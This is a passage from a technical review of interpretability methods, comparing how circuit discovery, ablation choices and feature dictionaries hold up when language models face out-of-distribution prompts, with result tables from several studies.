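| Learned mask with a sparsity penalty | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Using 30 steps instead of 10 did not improve integrated gradients. The weaker gradient methods gave different results from Matryoshka Attribution mainly for feed-forward blocks, and much less for attention heads. Patching in the repairing direction did little better than chance, probably because restoring one component rarely helps while the components it works with still have the wrong inputs.

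The new method's leading CPR score of 2.06 means that its circuits produced, on average, about twice the logit difference of the full model. Circuits can do this by leaving out components that favour the wrong answer, and the training objective rewards this because it maximises the logit difference. Such a circuit is good at the task but does not reproduce the model's behaviour, and an analyst studying an error needs the components it drops. On compactness, the new method barely beat integrated gradients with ten steps.

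The two scores differ more for edges, the connections between pairs of components. Matryoshka Attribution led the official leaderboard for edges with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But its average compactness on the validation set was 0.83, below the 0.93 that integrated gradients reached with the default number of steps. A variant trained more on small budgets closed most of this gap.

### Wrong signs in mathematics

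Ablating components one at a time and ablating them together gave very different results in a study of algebra errors. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) collected solutions in which a model wrote a plus for a minus, or the reverse, but otherwise calculated correctly. They used five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. For each case, they replayed the model's solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's logit minus the opposite sign's. They chose which components to test using 1,000 discovery cases and held out 2,253 others for confirmation.

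The table shows the average change in the lead for held-out errors on determinants. The last two columns show the effect of removing a set of late feed-forward blocks together, and the figures in brackets are the number of flips expected from removing random sets of five layers.

| Model | Strongest single head | Strongest single block | Blocks together | Signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | 22 of 126 (5.5) |
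| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | 41 of 192 (11.5) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | 11 of 142 (4.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | 24 of 147 (2.1) |
| Phi-4-14B | no held-out test | −0.21 | −0.19 | 2 of 150 (3.4) |

No single head tested flipped a held-out answer in any of the six model-task combinations that had a held-out head test. The researchers tested between 5 and 12 candidate heads in each, so they did not rule out the others. They were also comparing one head with several whole blocks, so for Qwen they zeroed all the heads in layer 77 at once, which flipped nothing either. In Gemma's integration errors, however, the difference between heads and feed-forward blocks almost disappeared. Removing the main heads together reduced the lead by 0.80, removing the feed-forward blocks together reduced it by 0.91, and each removal flipped five of 73 signs.

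Agarwal and colleagues interpret weak single effects and a strong joint effect as redundant writing with self-repair. Redundancy alone could explain some of the numbers. Gemma's two strongest blocks account for 0.90 of the lead when removed separately, so a joint effect of 1.24 could be little more than a sum of separate effects. But Qwen's joint effect is slightly more than five times that of its strongest block, which suggests an interaction. The paper's appendices give inconsistent descriptions of what the joint test removed. One describes mean ablation, and another describes removing only the part of each output along the "sign direction" (roughly the unembedding vector for "minus" with the vector for "plus" subtracted).

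The study also confirms that direct attribution can overestimate or underestimate a component's effect. One head in Phi had a larger direct contribution than any feed-forward block, but ablating it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and that effect disappeared when the team repeated the test. Heads in Gemma's layer 60 contributed almost nothing directly to the integration errors, yet ablating one of them lowered the lead by 0.45 on held-out cases.

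Finding where a model writes the sign did not show how easily an intervention could change it. The researchers subtracted three times each chosen block's component along the sign direction. On held-out cases where the model had written a minus, this flipped 93% of the signs in the most responsive combination of model and task but only about 4% in Phi. Yet the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of Phi's layers in nearly every case. Phi's wrong signs had a median lead of 17.8 logits on determinants, so even a large edit rarely changed the answer. In Llama, the same edit also made 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants wrong. The direction encodes "minus" rather than "error", so correcting a mistake with an edit does not necessarily identify its cause.

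The study does not show that these errors were OOD. The researchers did not compare the failed problems with a reference distribution, and the same late layers wrote both correct and incorrect signs. The results are useful here as evidence about ablation, but whether they extend to unfamiliar prompts remains untested.

### A bug that depends on the prompt format

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studies an error that is closer to an OOD failure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" correctly when the prompt ended in "Answer:", but wrongly when the question had the labels "Q:" and "A:". It also failed in at least 95% of runs with its official chat template. Fine-tuning presumably used the chat template more than any other format, so the failing prompts are OOD only relative to the plain "Answer:" format.

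When Sandoval copied the activations of entire layers from the plain format into the Q&A format, the model produced incoherent strings. Copying only the attention part at layer 10 repaired the answer in all 1,000 runs, but the same patch failed at layer 9 or 11. Copying in the opposite direction induced the error every time, so layer 10 passed both tests described above.

The paper describes the patch both as copying the attention outputs and as copying the attention patterns. Copying the outputs $\sum_j a_{ij} x_j W_{OV}$ transfers everything the heads wrote. Copying the patterns transfers only the weights $a_{ij}$, which are then applied to the Q&A prompt's own activations $x_j$. Success with patterns would show that the heads had been attending to the wrong positions, but success with outputs would not show what was wrong.

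The n of 1,000 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it seems to count repeated runs of one question at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token and repeated runs should agree. The reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore doesn't measure whether the patch works on other numbers. Sandoval tested five pairs of decimals. Two of them, 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11, produced the error in the Q&A format, and the patch repaired only the first.

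Sandoval claims that any eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair, while seven never are and odd-numbered heads never help. But Sandoval also writes that the repair needs all 32 heads, and reports in a figure caption that individual even heads succeed completely. The architecture does not treat even and odd heads differently, so the claim needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

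### Activations outside their normal range

Every method in this section can put the model into a state that no real prompt produces, and the model's behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Replacing a component's output with zeros or an average can clearly do this, as can the intermediate inputs used in integrated gradients and the mixed outputs used to train masks. Activation patching copies real outputs, but it can still combine one component's output from one prompt with another component's output from a different prompt in a way that never occurs naturally.

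Sandoval's patch produced incoherent strings, and he concludes that the two formats use incompatible representations. A simpler explanation may be that the patch joined parts of two prompts that did not line up. If it had replaced the full residual stream at every position, the remaining layers would have reproduced the first token of the working run.

Researchers have several ways to limit the problem:

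- **Take replacements from matched prompts.** The benchmark used by Arora and colleagues does this for every component outside the circuit.
- **Compare with random interventions of the same size.** When Agarwal and colleagues subtracted random directions matched in magnitude, they flipped one sign in 923 cases, so disturbance alone cannot explain the flips they got from the sign direction. Random controls also exposed a null result. In Phi, removing random sets of five layers reduced the lead by 2.70 on average, far more than removing the chosen blocks.
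- **Check outputs that should stay the same.** Subtracting the minus direction broke none of Llama's 72 correct plus signs on determinants. In Mistral-Small it broke 42 of 53, which suggests that the edit there did more than remove a push towards minus.
- **Choose the replacement by optimisation.** Arora and colleagues cite optimal ablation, a method by Li and Janson that looks for the constant output that does the least damage to the model's performance. Any damage left over is then harder to blame on a badly chosen constant.

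### Faithfulness under different ablations

Faithfulness scores depend on what the analyst puts in place of the components outside the circuit. Take the claim that head A alone is the circuit behind "Canberra" on the familiar prompt, and ignore any response from later components. Under zero ablation, A contributes 3.0 of the full 3.5, so faithfulness is 3.0/3.5, or 86%. If the other components instead take their values from the shifted prompt, the logit difference is 3.0 − 1.5 − 0.5 = +1.0. The fully replaced model scores −1.5 and the intact one +3.5, so faithfulness is

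$$\frac{1.0 - (-1.5)}{3.5 - (-1.5)} = 50\%$$

Both calculations use the same circuit and prompt, but the first measures A's share of the model's preference for "Canberra", while the second measures A's share of the difference between the two prompts. An analyst explaining the OOD error needs the second calculation, and would overlook B by relying on the first.

An ablation result is easier to interpret if the study reports the replacement values, the prompts they came from and the token positions involved, and repeats the calculation with at least one other reasonable choice. Reporting how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model also helps, because a circuit can match the full model's average logit difference while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. Even a score that is consistent across several kinds of ablation needs further checks, such as trying the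 method on a model whose circuit is already known or repeating the test on reworded prompts.

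## Testing whether an attribution survives a change of inputs

Researchers usually find a circuit on one narrow set of prompts. Before using it to explain the model's behaviour on other prompts, they need to know whether the same components have the same function there. They can score the old circuit on the new prompts, or search for a new circuit and compare it with the old one, but either check can give the wrong answer.

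### The indirect-object circuit on harder prompts

The best-known test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues described in 2023. Given a sentence like "After John and Mary arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to", it supplies "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). Its 26 attention heads work in three stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Previous-token and induction heads supply similar information by a second route.
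2. At the last word, inhibition heads read this record and reduce the attention that the next group of heads pays to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The presumed algorithm therefore lists the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one left over. It should fail when both names appear twice.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts to break the circuit. One variant inserts "Mary was happy." before John hands over the drink, so both names appear twice. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench.", so "Mary" appears three times and a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would choose "John". Both variants are ordinary English and are OOD only relative to the template on which Wang and colleagues found the circuit.

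The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names over 200 prompts per format. The original circuit has 110 edges, and the evaluation replaces everything outside it with averages.

| Prompt format | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

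GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher on the variants, though by a smaller margin. Surprisingly, the original circuit outperformed the full model on prompts that the circuit's algorithm shouldn't be able to solve.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation and named the effect "S2 hacking", after the second mention of the subject, John. In the original circuit, that mention is the only word with a path into the duplicate-token heads. Paths from other words hardly mattered on the original template, so the evaluation replaces them with averages. On the new prompts, this removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated, so the inhibition heads can suppress only "John" and the circuit gets the right answer.

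The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) divided its attention about equally between the second mentions of the two names. In the isolated circuit, it paid more than twice as much attention to "John" as to "Mary". Two other inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attended mainly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually answers correctly.

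Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the repeated mentions of "Mary", which added 10 edges for the first variant and 20 for the second. This reduced the circuit's error from 1.95 logits too high to 0.25 too low when "Mary" appears three times, but only from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low when it appears twice.

Neither variant required any new heads. The researchers measured how every head in the model affected the output and the later stages of the circuit, and the heads with the largest effects were already in the circuit. This is better evidence of reuse than the reported edge overlaps of 92% and 85%, which follow from keeping all 110 old edges and adding new ones.

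The same heads therefore help on the original template but do some harm on the variants, where the inhibition heads also suppress the right name. An analyst who only listed the important heads would get the same list for both formats and would not see why performance dropped.

It is still unclear what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. The model did better when "Mary" came first in the prompt, and head 2.2, a previous-token head, attended mostly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues propose that this head determines which name the model suppresses, but their evidence is largely the head's attention pattern, and they leave a fuller study to later work.

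### Scoring one variant's circuit on another

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a much broader test. They used GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four tasks:

- **IOI**, with changes such as a third person, a passive verb, or "Person X" in place of a name.
- **Entity binding**, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box.
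- **Addition**, in symbols or in words.
- **Sequence completion**, where the model continues a repeated list.

They wrote 32 variants in total. For each variant and model, they used attribution patching with integrated gradients on 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then scored the circuit on 200 held-out prompts from the same variant and from related ones.

Write $f(C_i, D_j)$ for the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts. The shortfall from using the wrong circuit is

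$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Some shortfall would arise by chance, so Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random resamples of the variant's test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points of faithfulness, with a median of 5.6. They counted a transfer as a failure if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

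The table counts pairs of variants, with each model's result as a separate pair.

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The largest losses came from changing which box the question was about. In Qwen, the circuit for the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. In the other direction, the eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, while the first box's own circuit scored 0.80.

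Rai and colleagues treat the failure of two circuits on each other's inputs as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Replacing names with letters produced this result in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit recovered 56% of the model's behaviour on letters, while the letter circuit recovered 83%. On names, the letter circuit recovered 60% and the name circuit 73%. Other failures were marginal. In one entity-binding pair, the transferred circuit recovered 92% of the model's behaviour, and its shortfall of 5.9 points just exceeded the floor of 5.3.

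The noise floor is also probably too low for this purpose. It measures how much a fixed circuit's score varies with the test prompts, but not how much the circuit would have changed if the researchers had found it on a different 600 prompts. Some of the smaller failures may be due to this variation in the circuit.

The test counts only shortfalls, so it doesn't penalise circuits for scoring above the full model. The eighth box's circuit overshot the full model on questions about the first box, with a score of 1.22, and still passed. For the same reason, the original IOI circuit would pass a similar test on both of Nainani and colleagues' variants, even though it misses the information that lowers the model's confidence. A stricter test would also limit how far a circuit can score above the full model.

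One of Rai and colleagues' IOI variants adds a clause about Mary talking on the phone, much like Nainani and colleagues' first variant. On this variant in GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.61, slightly above the 0.56 of the circuit found on the variant itself. On ordinary prompts, the variant's circuit scored 0.55 and the ordinary circuit scored 0.73. The result on the variant fits with the model reusing the original heads, though neither circuit recovered much more than half of the model's behaviour on these harder prompts.

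### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

A circuit can also score well on two kinds of prompt without the model treating them alike. To show this, Rai and colleagues found a circuit on a dataset that mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts. The results for Llama were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
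| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit matched or beat both specialised ones. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit seems to be largely two circuits side by side. The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with integrated gradients, but in only seven of nine tested with plain attribution patching.

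If a researcher pools familiar and shifted prompts before searching for a circuit, good scores on both would not show that one mechanism handles both. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping prompts by their attribution scores, then finding a circuit for each group. When they tried this on the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the groups mostly separated the two variants. The circuits showed a clear division in four of the seven pairs, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. For the other pairs, grouping by attribution was not consistently better than grouping at random.

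### Why low overlap does not prove a different mechanism

Instead of scoring circuits on each other's prompts, researchers often count the edges they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their edges, then

$$J = \frac{s}{2 - s}$$

Circuits that share 60% of their edges have an index of 0.43. Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would share about 5% of their selected edges, for an index of 0.026.

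An overlap index of 1 is not a realistic standard, since Rai and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts. Across variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. These medians are close, and a pair that transfers can have a lower overlap than one that doesn't. All three sequence-completion pairs in Llama transferred in both directions, with overlaps as low as 0.40, while an entity-binding pair in Qwen with an overlap of 0.48 transferred in neither.

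A circuit can change with the prompts partly because its edges are chosen by ranking their scores. If two edges carry much the same information and have scores of 0.101 and 0.099, a cut-off of 0.100 keeps only the first. A slightly different set of prompts could reverse their order and change the circuit, even though the model's computation is the same. Self-repair adds to the problem because, when components can compensate for one another, an analyst has several circuits to choose from.

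High overlap between two circuits does not show that they work the same way, because the same heads may receive different inputs in each, as on the IOI variants. Overlap is most useful for suggesting where two computations might differ. Researchers then need to intervene to find out whether the difference matters.

### How much circuits change when the data change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are. They worked with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on IOI, subject–verb agreement, and a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. They changed the prompts in three ways and repeated the search each time:

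- **Bootstrap resampling** draws prompts at random from the original dataset, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets.
- **Fresh datasets** come from the same generator as the original.
- **Paraphrased datasets** reword the prompts.

The first column of the table gives the average overlap they report. They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so these averages cover different tasks. The second column averages their results for only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests share.

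| Change to the prompts | Reported overlap | Overlap on shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased datasets | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise. A bootstrap sample does contain fewer distinct prompts, leaving out about 37% of the originals on average. But the bootstrapped circuits were also much worse at reproducing the model's answers. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, against 15% for circuits found with fresh datasets. Such a large difference suggests that something besides the resampling may have differed between the tests.

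The underlying scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues ablated each edge on each prompt and measured the exact effect. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects by attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging scores over too few prompts can therefore change which edges are included in the circuit.

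Analysts' choices had a large influence too. Across seven configurations of the method, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits for the year task had overlaps from 0.09 to 1.00 with a central circuit, even though six of the seven disagreed with the full model at a similar rate, on about 20% of prompts. Different circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, but the IOI results suggest another possibility. Five configurations produced IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and all five disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Circuits this small may barely affect the output, so their similar scores may come from whatever replaced the rest of the model. Small circuits can also look too stable. GPT-2's agreement circuits had an overlap of 1.00, apparently because each contained only one edge.

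A better scoring method can remove some of the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) replaced integrated gradients with conductance, which weights each gradient by how far the component's activation moves at that step. Across four models and three tasks, circuits found on separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with conductance as with integrated gradients. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

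Wording still affected circuits when the scoring was better. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Noise in single-prompt scores can't explain this division. They also found that circuits depended on the template in IOI and the year task, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

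These results are hard to compare directly with the 0.80 overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing. If each paraphrased dataset contains several wordings, averaging the scores over it could produce a similar mixed circuit every time, even if each wording has its own circuit. The study by Wu and colleagues also does not contradict the reuse of heads on the IOI variants, because circuits can share heads and still use different edges, and those variants kept most of the original sentence.

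Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, since a task has countless possible wordings. The overlaps alone do not establish this, for the reasons above. But Wu and colleagues also report one failed intervention, where they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another and it encouraged singular verbs instead. A systematic test would repeat this intervention across many pairs of templates, much as Rai and colleagues did with faithfulness.

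They also point out that faithfulness becomes erratic when the model's behaviour is close to zero, because the measure divides by the size of that behaviour. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 0.05 on a prompt, measured from a baseline of zero, and the circuit has 0.55. The two differ by half a logit, but faithfulness is 11. On one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues saw the distance from perfect faithfulness rise from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit. Rai and colleagues had to exclude a pair of variants for the same reason, after the pair's noise floor reached about 122 points.

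OOD prompts are especially likely to cause this problem because the model is more often unsure between two answers, which puts its logit difference near zero. Reporting the gap between the circuit and the model in logits avoids dividing by that small number. It also shows that the IOI circuit's excess was real, since the circuit's logit difference exceeded the full model's by 1.95 when "Mary" appeared three times.

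### Feature dictionaries on unfamiliar text

Some attributions divide activations into features instead of heads or neurons, using a learned dictionary of directions. The dictionary may belong to a sparse autoencoder or to a transcoder, which reconstructs a feed-forward block's output from features chosen by reading the block's input. In both cases, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_k z_k d_k + b$$

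where $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, $d_k$ its direction and $b$ a constant vector. Unlike a neuron's value vector, $d_k$ is not one of the model's own weights. Researchers fit it to activations from some body of text, and it may fit other text badly.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, describe this mismatch geometrically. On any body of text, a layer's activations vary mostly within a limited set of directions, its active subspace. When the text changes, this subspace can rotate away from the one that the dictionary covers best. If $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ are the matrices that project a vector onto the two subspaces, the "faithfulness gap" is

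$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the simplest case, each subspace is a single line. If all the new activations lie along a line 30 degrees from the dictionary's, projecting them onto the dictionary's line loses $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of their squared length. Lim and colleagues prove general upper and lower bounds on this avoidable loss, both proportional to $\Delta^2$.

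Their remedy rotates the dictionary into the new active subspace, then refits its directions, using about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors from the new text. The feature activations $z_k$ do not change. They tested it on web text from after the models' training cutoffs, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to provoke false statements. The table shows results for transcoders. Each score measures how far the output logit falls when they remove the 32 most important features, scaled so higher values mean the features matter more.

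| Model and text | Original dictionary | Realigned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, later web text | 1.017 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 small, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 small, misleading prompts | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, later web text | 1.091 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Pythia-1.4B, misleading prompts | 1.021 | 1.693 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, with a public sparse autoencoder and the misleading prompts, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

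These comparisons show that realignment helps on unfamiliar text. Measuring how much faithfulness the original dictionaries had lost would also require their scores on familiar text. Lim and colleagues show a loss more directly in a small two-layer network, where both the gap and the reconstruction error grew as they shifted the inputs further.

The gap does not fully explain faithfulness either. On the misleading prompts, rotating GPT-2's dictionary without refitting it closed the gap completely, but the faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Training a new dictionary on the shifted text also lowered the score, to 0.53. A dictionary can therefore cover the right subspace, or come from the right text, and still identify features that matter less to the output.

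The most worrying result for attribution comes from a single example in which GPT-2 should predict "American". Lim and colleagues measured how much more three features raised the logits of nationality words than those of unrelated words. With the original dictionary, the total difference was −0.55, so the features seemed to work against nationality words. With the realigned dictionary, it was +1.39. The model and the feature activations were the same, so the change of sign came entirely from the dictionary.

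### Predicting whether an unfamiliar answer is correct

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mechanism found on familiar inputs to predict whether the model will answer an unfamiliar input correctly, rather than testing whether a whole circuit transfers. Its main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate result that the model must compute, which the paper calls a causal variable.

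Suppose the task is to say whether an item's price falls between two limits. One possible variable is whether the price is above the lower limit. The method then has three steps:

1. **Locate the variable on familiar inputs.** The analyst looks for a part of the model's activations that carries it. Patching that part from one prompt into another should change the answer exactly as the hypothesis predicts. If the price in the first prompt is too low, for example, a "yes" in the second should become "no".
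2. **Take the value from the test input.** The analyst runs the model on the unfamiliar prompt, copies the same part of its activations, and inserts it into familiar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. **Use the outcome as a prediction.** If the inserted value has the effect it should have, the model has probably computed the variable properly on the unfamiliar prompt, and the method predicts a correct answer. If not, it predicts an error.

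The rest of the computation works on the familiar prompts, so a wrong result after the insertion is evidence that the inserted value caused the error.

A second method, value probing, skips the insertion. It trains a probe to read the variable's value from the same location and bases the prediction on the probe's output. This takes less compute at test time, but it works only if the probe still works on unfamiliar inputs. The bracket-sequence study showed that a probe can fail on such inputs while the model still answers correctly.

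Huang and colleagues used five tasks: IOI, the price task, recalling facts about entities in the RAVEL dataset, answering MMLU questions, and following an instruction to withhold knowledge of Harry Potter. On out-of-distribution inputs, predictions based on causal variables were more reliable than predictions based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

This suggests that a variable located on familiar inputs can remain informative after a shift. But the method depends on a correct hypothesis about the task, which is easier to form for price limits than for general-knowledge questions. It also predicts whether an answer will be correct but doesn't identify the component that caused an error. A failed insertion shows that the variable's value was wrong or unusable by the time it reached the chosen location, though any earlier head or feed-forward block could be responsible.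 Finding which one would require patching those components on the failing prompt.

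## Small transformers trained from scratch on controlled tasks

A researcher who trains a small transformer from scratch chooses the training data and can design test inputs that differ from it in one respect. Small models also take so little compute to train that the researcher can repeat the training hundreds of times with different random seeds, to check whether a finding holds for the task in general or only for one training run. The researcher still has to discover how each model solves the task, which isn't necessary for models built around a known circuit.

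### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a sequence of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

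- **The counting rule** gives "true" if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- **The nesting rule** gives "true" if, in addition, $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened.

Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither. The OOD test set contained 1,000 sequences that satisfied only the counting rule. The table shows one example of each kind, along with a cruder rule that some models followed.

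| Sequence | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First symbol opens | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | True | Training |
| `())())` | False | False | True | Training |
| `())(()` | True | False | True | OOD test only |

In the last sequence, the running total $o(j) - c(j)$ goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The counts match at the end, but the −1 at the third symbol breaks the nesting rule. Li and colleagues scored OOD accuracy by the nesting rule, so a model that follows it perfectly gets 100% and a model that only counts gets 0%.

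The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also used three settings of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. For each combination they trained 15 models, which differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences, but changing either the initial weights or the data order could change out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

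When Li and colleagues grouped the models by their answers to the OOD sequences, three clusters appeared:

- **Counting models** had OOD accuracy near 0%. Most one-layer models were in this cluster, along with some three-layer ones.
- **Nesting models** had high OOD accuracy, and all had two or three layers.
- **First-symbol models** answered "true" whenever the sequence began with an opening parenthesis. About 55% of the OOD sequences begin with a closing one, so these models scored about 55%. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay.

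The first-symbol models cannot rely only on their OOD rule for familiar sequences, because it would misjudge half of the false training sequences and give 75% accuracy, but they scored at least 99%. Li and colleagues suggest that these models learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs. Many other one-layer models passed through a stage with the same OOD accuracy, and weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits, eliminated the cluster. These results are suggestive, but intervening on the supposed leftover circuit would test the explanation more directly.

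The clusters are also less distinct than their names suggest. Only three of the 270 models rejected every OOD sequence, and only 28 rejected at least 90% of them. The behaviour of three-layer models ranged widely between the two main rules. Li and colleagues argue that models either follow a rule or don't, but this claim fits the one-layer models better than the three-layer ones.

### Heads that track depth

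A single layer can compare the total counts, but the nesting rule also requires a check at every position. Two layers can do this if the first computes the running total at each position and the second detects negative totals. This may be why no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of this check in the attention from the end-of-sequence token, where the models give their answers. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. A head tracks violations on a sequence if some threshold on its attention weights separates all the violations from all the other positions. For example, the only violation in `())(()` is the third symbol, so a head that gives it a weight of 0.4 and every other symbol less than 0.2 tracks violations on that sequence. They count a head as depth-tracking, or "hierarchical" in their terms,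 if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the sequences that contain both kinds of position.

Nearly all these heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the sequence's last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to non-violations. On familiar data, 81% of the models with depth-tracking heads had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

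Some heads changed roles on the OOD sequences. Of the heads that tracked depth on familiar data, 23% no longer met the definition of depth tracking. Another group, 25% of the sign-matching heads, still tracked depth but switched to consistently favouring violations, even though the last position of an OOD sequence is never a violation. No violation-detecting head became sign-matching.

The design of the training data may explain the switches. Correctly nested sequences contain no violations, so Li and colleagues could classify heads only on the false training sequences, where the final running total is always above or below zero, whereas in every OOD sequence it is exactly zero. A head can meet the definition of sign-matching on those training sequences without behaving consistently when a violation occurs but the total returns to zero. A head that appears to switch may therefore not have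 changed its mechanism.

### Predicting which rule a model learned

Models in which a head tracked depth on familiar data usually followed the nesting rule on OOD data. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the OOD sequences, but only 68% of all the models that rejected more than half had a detectable depth-tracking head.

Two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway, so the 96% partly reflects the choice of architecture. Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with two other predictors. One used only each model's depth, width and weight decay. The other was a standard classifier trained on 15 attention statistics that make no reference to nesting, such as the largest attention weight and how late in the sequence attention falls. The table shows how often each predictor ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above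 a randomly chosen model of another kind. Chance is 0.50.

| Predictor | New models, known settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-tracking head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For a new model trained with familiar settings, the settings predicted OOD behaviour better than the attention heads did. For a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictors had not seen, the settings were almost useless, but attention was still somewhat predictive. In both cases, the attention statistics did slightly better than the depth-tracking heads. Attention on familiar data therefore helps predict OOD behaviour, even without an understanding of what the heads are doing.

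### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

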